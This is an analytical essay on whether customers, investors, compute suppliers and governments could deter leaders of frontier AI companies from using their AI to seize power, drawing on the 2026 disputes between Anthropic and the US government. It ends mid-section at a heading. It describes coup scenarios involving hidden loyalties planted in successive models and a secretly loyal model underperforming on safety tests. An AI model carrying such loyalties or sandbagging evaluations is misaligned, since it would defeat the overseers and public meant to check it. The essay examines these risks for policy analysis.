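# Whether customers, investors and compute suppliers deter AI company leaders from seizing power

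## The argument that partners would punish a seizure of power

Frontier AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, develop the most capable AI models. They are expensive to run, and much of their money and equipment comes from outside. Businesses, individuals and governments pay to use the models, and shareholders and lenders provide capital. Other companies make the chips and own many of the data centers that provide the computing power, or compute, to train and run the models.

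Some researchers fear that the leaders of an AI company could one day use its AI to take political power. A common-sense reply is that they would be deterred by the company's dependence on its partners, because customers would stop paying, investors would stop funding it and data center owners would switch off the machines. The strength of this deterrent varies with each relationship, and depends above all on what the partner can see and how fast it can withdraw.

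In remarks reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a danger. He said this was because the companies control large data centers, have the most expertise with frontier models and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users daily.

### What an AI-enabled seizure would be

The fullest treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged in April 2025 that this was far beyond the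 systems of the day. They expect the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In the corporate version, the people who run a frontier AI company use its systems to take or hold political power outside the law.

Advanced AI would make seizing power easier. An AI workforce could obey one person without the reluctance that soldiers and civil servants show toward illegal orders. A chief executive could also direct the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on until a later generation controlled military equipment. And a few executives might have sole access to capabilities that nobody outside the company could match.

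In one scenario in Forethought's report, a company's AI automates AI research, then other work, and replaces the company's employees. The company takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and takes the title of acting head of state.

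Davidson, the guest on episode 46 of the AI research podcast AXRP, called the corporate coup a more speculative idea because it has little historical precedent. The nearest precedents are the "banana republics", poor countries in which a rich American fruit company arranged a coup to suit its interests. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to take over. Davidson knew of no case and offered two explanations. Weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and several rival manufacturers would have to collude. In both explanations, the manufacturer depends on the cooperation of others. Davidson thought AI could remove both obstacles, through autonomous weapons and through a market with only one to three leading developers.

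Seizures of power differ in how visible they are. In an overt seizure, the leaders openly defy the government, use force or announce that they are in charge. A secret seizure relies on loyalties that stay concealed until someone calls on them, and a gradual one may never include such a moment. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a president can centralize power in plain sight by claiming the authority to do so, whereas a company would have to hide what it was doing, perhaps for years, while outsiders invented new tests that might expose it.

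Hadshar, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches global problems and careers, described a quieter outcome in which secretly loyal government systems ignore some orders and follow others. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* extends this gradual route in a hypothetical scenario where executives of two AI companies use the risk assessments and recommendations their systems write to steer a national council. The executives could take over the council outright but don't need to.

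The deterrence argument applies to an open seizure of power. It applies less well to a secret or gradual one, because a data center owner cannot punish a plot it has not discovered, and a customer has no obvious moment to cancel when a leader's influence grows a little each month.

### Who supplies what

In this section, a "partner" is any outside party that trades with or finances an AI company. Anthropic has many partners. According to the market-data firm PitchBook (2026), business customers made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, and more than 1,000 of them were each worth over $1 million a year. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute needs across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. These suppliers are cloud hosts, companies that own or operate the data centers where the models run.

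AI companies and their compute suppliers have made large, long-term commitments to each other. The investment firm InterCapital describes an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of $8 billion already invested, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic's agreement that month with Google and the chip designer Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a right to cancel. OpenAI also depends on outside hosts, including Amazon, with which it has a $38 billion contract (CRN, *AWS' $38 Billion OpenAI Deal*).

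Governments differ somewhat from other partners because they both buy AI and regulate it. Prospective shareholders could read in the headline of *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that "the government can shut it down". Anthropic sought those shareholders with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells stock to the public.

| Partner | What it supplies | To whom |
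| --- | --- | --- |
| Business and individual customers | Revenue | All frontier AI companies; Anthropic earns mostly from businesses |
| Governments | Revenue, and legal permission to operate | Companies that sell to them or fall under their laws |
| Cloud hosts | Data centers, power and working chips | Anthropic (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX); OpenAI (Amazon, among others) |
| Chip makers | New chips, in deliveries spread over years | Cloud hosts, and AI companies directly |
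| Shareholders and lenders | Capital | All frontier AI companies, or their parent companies |
| Sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) | Capital | AI companies and data center projects |

Some partners have more than one role. Amazon, for example, is both Anthropic's cloud host and a shareholder, and PitchBook warned that Anthropic's revenue growth might look weaker without Amazon and Google. A partner with several roles can do more damage to the AI company by leaving, but it would also lose more itself.

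### The argument at its strongest

A model is useful only while it runs, which takes chips, a building to house them and electricity, all billed monthly. AI Now Institute, a policy research group, stresses that companies still need compute after training, because each answer to a user requires it. At the contract rate, Anthropic owes SpaceX alone about $41 million a day. A leader who wanted to turn such a company's AI against a government would therefore need continued cooperation from firms the leader does not control.

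Those firms, in turn, depend on the rule of law. Amazon's claim to $100 billion of future spending has value because courts enforce contracts, and shares in a company have value because the law restrains the people who run it. A ruler above the law could cancel the debt, confiscate the data center and ignore the shareholders. Partners would therefore have a selfish reason for withdrawal (deciding to stop buying, funding, hosting or supplying), so the argument does not depend on their caring about democracy.

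Even armies have needed other people's cooperation to run a country. Davidson told AXRP about a military coup in Ghana after which dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. A company without an army would start from a weaker position, at least until its AI could serve as one.

Forethought, which takes the danger seriously, recommends "vertical disintegration" as one safeguard. This would keep different stages of AI production in different companies so that no single company decides everything. It adds that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would try only if they had a clear chance. A check that works some of the time may be enough against an opportunist, because the prospect of partners withdrawing only has to discourage the attempt, not defeat it.

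### What has to be true

A partner poses a real threat to a leader who tries to seize power only if it notices the attempt in time, is willing to act, can withdraw something the leader needs, and does so before the leader can manage without it.

Everyone would see an overt seizure of power when it happened, but partners might not notice the preparations until it was too late to respond effectively. In the drone scenario, customers and investors finance the factories because the company looks like an extraordinarily successful business until the final step. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A leader could also have a secretly loyal model underperform on safety tests.

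Partners' willingness to punish a seizure of power depends partly on money. If Amazon left, it would lose an enormous customer and reduce the value of its own shareholding. Willingness also depends on the law, which may be unclear. A real crisis might look like a dispute in which the company and the government each claim to be within their rights, rather than a coup. Forethought asks what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and a cloud host's lawyers would face the same question when interpreting a contract. Each partner would also have to guess what the others planned to do.

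Partners also differ greatly in leverage, meaning how much of what the leader needs they can withdraw before the leader can do without it. A customer who leaves takes away revenue, but the models keep running unless a host stops the machines. Morningstar counts Anthropic's spread of suppliers as a strength because it protects against shortages, but that spread also limits what any one host could take away.

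Partners have less leverage the longer the company keeps receiving what they supply after they decide to withdraw. A right to cancel with several months' notice would do little to deter an attempt that takes weeks. The argument would also be weaker if AI could replace the company's staff and earn money without its current customers, because the leader would need less of what partners provide. Forethought expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do both.

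### A rough calculation

A simple product puts the conditions together:

expected loss = chance of noticing × chance of acting, once the partner has noticed × share of capacity removed in time

Suppose a cloud host has a 0.5 chance of noticing an attempt and a 0.4 chance of acting if it notices, and could cut off 30% of the company's compute soon enough to matter. The leader's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 30% = 6% of the company's compute, though the actual outcome would be a one in five chance of losing 30% and otherwise no loss. These inputs are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

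The terms multiply, so a high value for one does little to offset a low value for another. If the plot is secret and the chance of noticing drops to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.006. Doubling the host's share of the compute would raise it only to 0.012.

The product doesn't show whether the loss would stop the plan. Losing 30% of the company's compute would stop a plan that needs three-quarters of it, but not one that needs only half. The product also doesn't show whether partners' decisions are correlated. If three hosts like the one above each supply 30% of the compute, the expected loss is 18% whether they decide independently or always act together. But the chance that all three leave, taking 90% of the compute with them, is 0.8% if they decide independently and 20% if they always act together.

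Deterrence also depends on the leader's state of mind, which the formula leaves out. An overconfident leader may ignore a real one-in-five risk, while a cautious one may give up over a smaller risk. Filan suggested on AXRP that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives, so even a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe should make them hesitate. Filan was talking about an AI turning on the plotters, but the same caution would make a modest threat of withdrawal by partners a stronger deterrent than the formula suggests.

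### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Hadshar's doubts concern how likely others are to notice a seizure of power and act against it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, not even today's elites or the AI companies that expect to lose the race, and asked why the vast majority would not win.

Hadshar's first answer was that institutions that evolved to work at a human pace may not respond in time if AI progress becomes very rapid. Another was that outsiders might be confused, either by the pace of events or by powerful people who deliberately obscure what they are doing. They might not know who had the best models or the most compute, and might be unable to tell ordinary collusion among business elites from a permanent loss of their own power. War, unemployment and arguments over the rights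 of AI systems could also distract them. Finally, so much money might be available that the leading players could buy off those in a position to oppose them.

Commercial partners are better placed than the general public on some of these counts, because they are fewer, employ lawyers, and know what the company buys from them. They are arguably worse placed on money. Hadshar expects that very high returns to capital could make anyone who owns capital rich, and shareholders in the leading AI company would be among the first to benefit.

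Hadshar conceded that people would "fight tooth and nail" where the danger was easy to see and nothing else seemed more pressing. Once an overt seizure began, the danger would at least be visible. Partners could still act too slowly, or could prefer to keep shares that were rising with the company's power.

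## Business and individual customers

Many of an AI company's customers could stop buying within a day, because most businesses that buy AI pay for what they use and have promised little or no future spending. A leader who planned to seize power would worry about losing customers only if many of them left at once.

Anthropic disclosed its revenue and the terms of its customer contracts in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, and updated the figures a week later.

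### How AI companies sell their models

Businesses that build AI into their own software usually buy metered access. The software sends text to the model over the internet, and the customer pays by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper models in Anthropic's Claude family, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Fable 5.1, which handles long and demanding projects, costs five times as much. Customers can also hand a whole task to an agent, an AI system that calls the model repeatedly as it works, so the bill depends more on how much work they delegate than on how many people they employ. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) includes a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in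 one month. Spending can fall just as suddenly, because the charges stop when the customer's software stops calling the model.

Subscriptions bring in steadier money. Individuals pay Anthropic $20 a month for the basic plan and $100 or $200 for higher limits. Small teams pay by the seat, monthly or yearly. Large organizations can pay an annual fee for each seat plus metered charges for what their staff use.

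Many businesses instead buy through a cloud company where they already have an account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run platforms that sell AI models to developers and companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell this way, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that draws on Reuters, put Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces at $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales.

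Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic has also increasingly tried to move business customers into contracts that last several years and that they cannot cancel. These customers commit to a minimum amount of spending and get cheaper tokens in return.

| How the customer buys | What it pays for | When the payments can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
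| Metered access | Tokens used | At once, apart from bills for past use |
| Monthly subscription | A plan with usage limits | At the next renewal, within a month |
| Annual seats | Access for each employee | At the next renewal, within a year |
| Resale through a cloud | Usually tokens used | At once for Claude, though any spending promised to the cloud is still owed |
| Fixed multi-year contract | A minimum amount of spending | At the end of the contract, unless the customer breaks it |

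In every row the customer can stop using the model immediately. Only the money takes longer.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue could leave

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of this, or roughly 80%, came from metered use. According to Sacra's account of the amended filing, metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions the other $6.9 billion.

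Much of this revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that customers could reduce their use or end their contracts with limited or no notice. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, said the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

Customers' binding commitments to Anthropic are small compared with its sales. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to record, and by the end of September it had $13.8 billion. That total covered the coming years, but it was less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone, which was almost $17 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that the timing of the contracted revenue is also uncertain, because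 Anthropic records much of it only when customers use the service.

Many customers pay in arrears, so cash would keep arriving for a while after they left. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud platforms were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Revenue in that year's last quarter was about $2 billion, so the unpaid bills equaled roughly six weeks of sales. For metered customers, the withdrawal time (the delay between a party's decision to leave and the company's loss of what that party supplies) is therefore close to zero for new revenue and perhaps six weeks for cash.

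If Anthropic succeeds in selling more fixed contracts, customers will be less able to cut off its revenue quickly. A business that had committed to five years of spending could stop using Claude the day after an overt seizure, but it would still owe the money. It might refuse to pay and argue that the company's lawbreaking had released it from the contract. Anthropic would then have to sue in the courts its leaders were defying. Buyers also have commercial reasons to stay flexible. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises them to resist long-term contracts, and adds that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost.

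### The largest customers

A company that gets most of its revenue from a few customers could lose it if those customers left. Anthropic was closer to that position in 2025 than it is now. Its two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue that year, or roughly $550 million. An earlier report in The Information, which 程 cites, had put the top two customers' combined share at 30%, or about $1.2 billion of about $4 billion in annualized revenue.

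No customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. The two largest must therefore have supplied between 10% and 20% together. The top five's share was lower in the third quarter, at 21%.

Anthropic did not name the two customers of 2025. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it would be one of the two if the guess is right, but 程's description of the filing doesn't settle whether it is. In the documented relationship with SpaceX, Anthropic is the customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed buyer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by withholding compute, which is a supplier's leverage rather than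 a customer's.

Below the top five, the revenue is spread widely. Some 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. They spent an average of $2.2 million each, less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at around $230 each. A typical large customer could leave without Anthropic's leaders noticing, and several thousand would have to leave together to do serious damage.

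A cloud company that sells an AI company's models could stop sales to many businesses at once. More than 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon's service alone, and if Amazon removed Claude from its catalog, all of them would have to buy directly from Anthropic or choose another model. Amazon would lose its commission and annoy its own customers, which is a good reason not to do this in an ordinary commercial dispute but would be a weaker one during an attempted coup.

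### OpenAI's subscribers

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and individual subscriptions long drove OpenAI's growth. *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August, up from $25 billion in February. It attributes the growth partly to newer products for businesses, including ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex. The exact split of OpenAI's revenue between subscribers and businesses is harder to establish than Anthropic's. Comparisons of the two companies' total revenue are also unreliable, because Anthropic counts the full price of some sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts some of these sales only after the provider has taken its share.

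Individual subscribers can leave more easily than businesses can, because they have no procurement department to consult or software to rewrite and can cancel in a few minutes. But they number in the millions and have little contact with one another, and to hurt a company that depends on subscriptions, most of them would have to be angry about the same thing in the same month. One business that cancels $10 million a year in spending does as much damage as about 40,000 people who each cancel a $20 monthly subscription.

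### What slows customers down

A business that has built software around one model cannot always replace it quickly, because its programmers have written and tested instructions for that model, and another may respond differently. Switching takes more work if the customer also runs its agents on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic's Managed Agents service supplies the environment in which agents run, and customers configure the agents' tools and permissions. They can also store instructions for recurring jobs and connect Claude to their company's files. A customer that switched would have to rebuild much of this elsewhere.

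Staff also get used to a tool. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and retraining even a fraction of them would take time. 格隆汇 reports that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, cut the time it takes to launch a feature from 24 days to five after its engineers started using Claude's coding tool. A manager at such a company would hesitate to give up the tool, particularly if competitors kept it.

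Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it harder for customers to leave. Rolfes told Morningstar that one of Anthropic's main challenges was to become so deeply integrated into its clients' work that switching would be almost impossible. This is still a goal, which suggests that many customers can leave today.

A business that has promised to spend a certain amount on Amazon's cloud may find it convenient to use part of that on Claude, which Amazon resells. But the contract ties the business to Amazon more than to Anthropic, because the business can drop Claude and still keep its promise by buying something else from Amazon, including another company's model.

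### What speeds them up

Some products already offer several companies' models, so their users can leave one company by changing a setting. Cursor sells access to Claude and to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and GitHub Copilot lets its users choose among Claude, GPT and Gemini. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*, from the time of GPT-5, Cursor and GitHub Copilot could themselves change suppliers "with relatively little friction". Cursor has since built its own model on top of one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose models anyone can download and adapt.

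Businesses that buy directly often keep more than one supplier too. Sacra finds that companies commonly use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

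These examples show that customers can switch. They are weaker evidence that customers would switch to punish a leader, because they all involve price, quality or competition. Consumer boycotts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic come closer to showing whether customers act on political motives.

Switching also requires a good alternative. In late 2026 several companies sell models of similar quality, so a customer that leaves one loses little. If one company pulled far ahead, customers who left it would have to use a clearly worse model and would be at a disadvantage to those who stayed.

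Even good rivals might not have the capacity to serve every customer who wanted to leave Claude. Survey data in InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* put Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at 42% to 54%, about twice OpenAI's. If much of that demand moved in a week, other developers would need many spare chips to serve it, and Rolfes names compute and energy as the industry's biggest constraints. The first customers to leave would easily find capacity elsewhere, but later ones might have to wait or do without.

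### What customers could see, and what they would risk

Customers see the answers they get and the bills they pay, but almost nothing of how the company uses its models internally. They also cannot easily confirm which model is answering them. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, but the company has no plans to deploy it. A customer would therefore be unlikely to discover that a model had a hidden loyalty or that the company's leaders had a secret plan to seize power.

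The company can also cut off its customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and enforcing those rules means giving up some of that money. A leader who had seized power could use the same controls to cut off businesses that protested. A bank or software company that relied on Claude for its daily work could lose far more from being cut off than the roughly $2.2 million Anthropic would lose from its departure. Some customers would therefore keep quiet even if they opposed the leader.

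### If half the metered revenue disappeared

Suppose an overt seizure did provoke a mass departure, and Anthropic lost half of its consumption-based revenue within a month. That revenue was about $13.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (the nine-month figure minus the first-half figure), so half is $6.6 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter as $9.863 billion, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue.

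| Billions of dollars per quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | After the departures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption-based revenue | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Subscription revenue | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Total revenue | 17.0 | 10.4 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Left for everything else | 7.1 | 0.5 |

Revenue from the remaining customers would just about cover the compute bill, but not salaries and other costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. With $6.6 billion less revenue and the same expenses, it would have lost about $7.2 billion, though those expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic would also save some of the fees it pays to cloud providers.

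Anthropic would lose slightly less in the first quarter. If the revenue disappeared steadily over the first month, the company would lose $1.1 billion that month and $2.2 billion in each of the next two, or $5.5 billion in all.

Losing this revenue would be a disaster for an ordinary business. The loss is 11 times the roughly $600 million that Anthropic estimated it lost between the second and third quarters by cutting its prices. But total revenue would fall only to $10.4 billion, not far below the $11.6 billion of the second quarter, when the company was already making an adjusted operating profit. Anthropic would have difficulty because it has since bought much more compute, and that bill is due to grow, with $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments falling due in the year from October 2026. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of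 September, so it could keep paying for some time if it still had access to the money.

Assuming that half the metered revenue would be lost favors the deterrence argument. Thousands of businesses would have to act in the same few weeks, and many would disrupt their own work by doing so. If one-tenth were lost, the reduction would be $1.3 billion a quarter, which is less than the revenue Anthropic added in an average month between the second and third quarters.

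### Why a leader could carry on without the revenue

Lost sales would cut off a company's computing power only if the company ran short of cash and missed payments, and its compute suppliers then decided to end service. With reserves like Anthropic's, that could take many months. A leader who expected to control a government by then might regard the lost income as temporary and hope to replace it with taxes or confiscated property.

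In the short run, a mass departure of customers could even leave the leader with more compute, because the chips that had been answering their requests would be free for other work, such as running agents for the plot. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly a quarter of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. If each customer's share of that cost matches its share of revenue, losing half the metered business would free about a tenth of the company's compute.

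## Government customers

Most customers can hurt an AI company only by taking their money elsewhere, but a government can also give orders to the company and its suppliers. In 2026 the US government used both kinds of power against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The purchases at stake were small, but the orders threatened billions of dollars of revenue. One order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer the same day.

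### What a government can do

As a buyer, a government can end a contract or pick another supplier. As a sovereign it can also blacklist a company, control its exports or compel it to supply. (Some foreign states own shares in AI companies as well, which gives them a different kind of influence.)

| Power | Legal basis in the United States | What the government can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop buying | Contract and procurement law | End its own use of the models |
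| Blacklist | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Exclude the company from sensitive government systems, including as a subcontractor |
| Control exports | Export regulations, which officials can apply to one company by letter | Require a license before foreigners can use a model |
| Compel supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make companies accept defense orders and fill them first |

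The two blacklisting laws differ in scope. Judge Rita Lin explained the older one, Section 3252, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Congress passed it in 2010 to protect military networks from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. Before using it, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The secretary cannot use it to keep a company out of other agencies, or to stop defense contractors from buying its products for unrelated work. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

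Export controls can take effect faster, because the Commerce Department can tell a company that it now needs a license by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

Instead of withdrawing its business, the government can use the Defense Production Act to get more of a product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but blacklisted the company instead. Anthropic's lawsuits therefore did not settle whether the Act can force a company to supply a model without limits on its use, or how quickly it could do so.

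### From a contract clause to a national ban

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

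On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic still refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because together they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

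Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, removed Claude from its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page justification for the blacklisting afterward, on March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. On March 5 the department gave its offices 180 days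 to remove Claude.

Officials were still negotiating during this period. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "we are very close here".

Accounts differ on whether the department then canceled the contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that it did. But the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin attributed this to the court's temporary order, which had stopped the ban.

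### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 law. Lin's court in California heard the other claims.

On March 26, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. Lin also rejected the department's original fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot see how the department uses it, change it or shut it down. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

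On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The judges gave less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the military's need to choose its own AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, so the department could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse some tasks.

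On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive branch's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. For now, the Defense Department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling prevents agencies from enforcing the wider ban.

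### The export controls of June 2026

In a move unrelated to the contract, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on June 12 about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could have access to the models anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

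Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. It cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the US order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The warning that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon, Anthropic's cloud host, reseller and shareholder. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and took their findings to the White House. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find the same ones. Amazon may have been alarmed or may have wanted to hinder a competitor. Either way, a partner had set off a government-ordered shutdown without withdrawing its services or investment, which is a much easier way for a host to act on its worries.

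About two weeks later, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

| Interval | Time |
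| --- | --- |
| Hegseth's ultimatum to Trump's ban | 3 days |
| Ban to the first agencies cutting off Claude | Hours |
| Ban to the signed designation | 4 days |
| Ban to Lin's order suspending it | 27 days |
| Export letter to the shutdown of both models | Same day |
| Export letter to the return of both models | 19 days |

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The agreement was worth at most $200 million, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly over two years. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion, up from $4.7 billion the quarter before, and that increase was 34 times the size of the agreement. Losing the whole $200 million in the second quarter would have reduced that quarter's revenue by less than 2%.

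Investors also kept backing Anthropic after the ban. They valued it at $380 billion on February 12, two weeks before the ban, and at $965 billion on May 28. Some consumers rallied to the company, and the reporter Barbara Booth noted that Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart the day after the ban.

Of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI most clearly gained from the Defense Department's break with the company. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the department. In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would use several suppliers from then on. Outside the military, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

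Lin suspended the most sweeping of the government's orders after less than four weeks, so Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that the orders were harmless. In that time, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. The company estimated that a full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the Defense Department's agreement. Anthropic had an interest in showing the court a large loss, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

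The export order's cost is harder to isolate. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the order's 19 days, but the order was brief and covered only two models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns shareholders of more trouble of this kind, including "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

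### Why orders reach further than purchases

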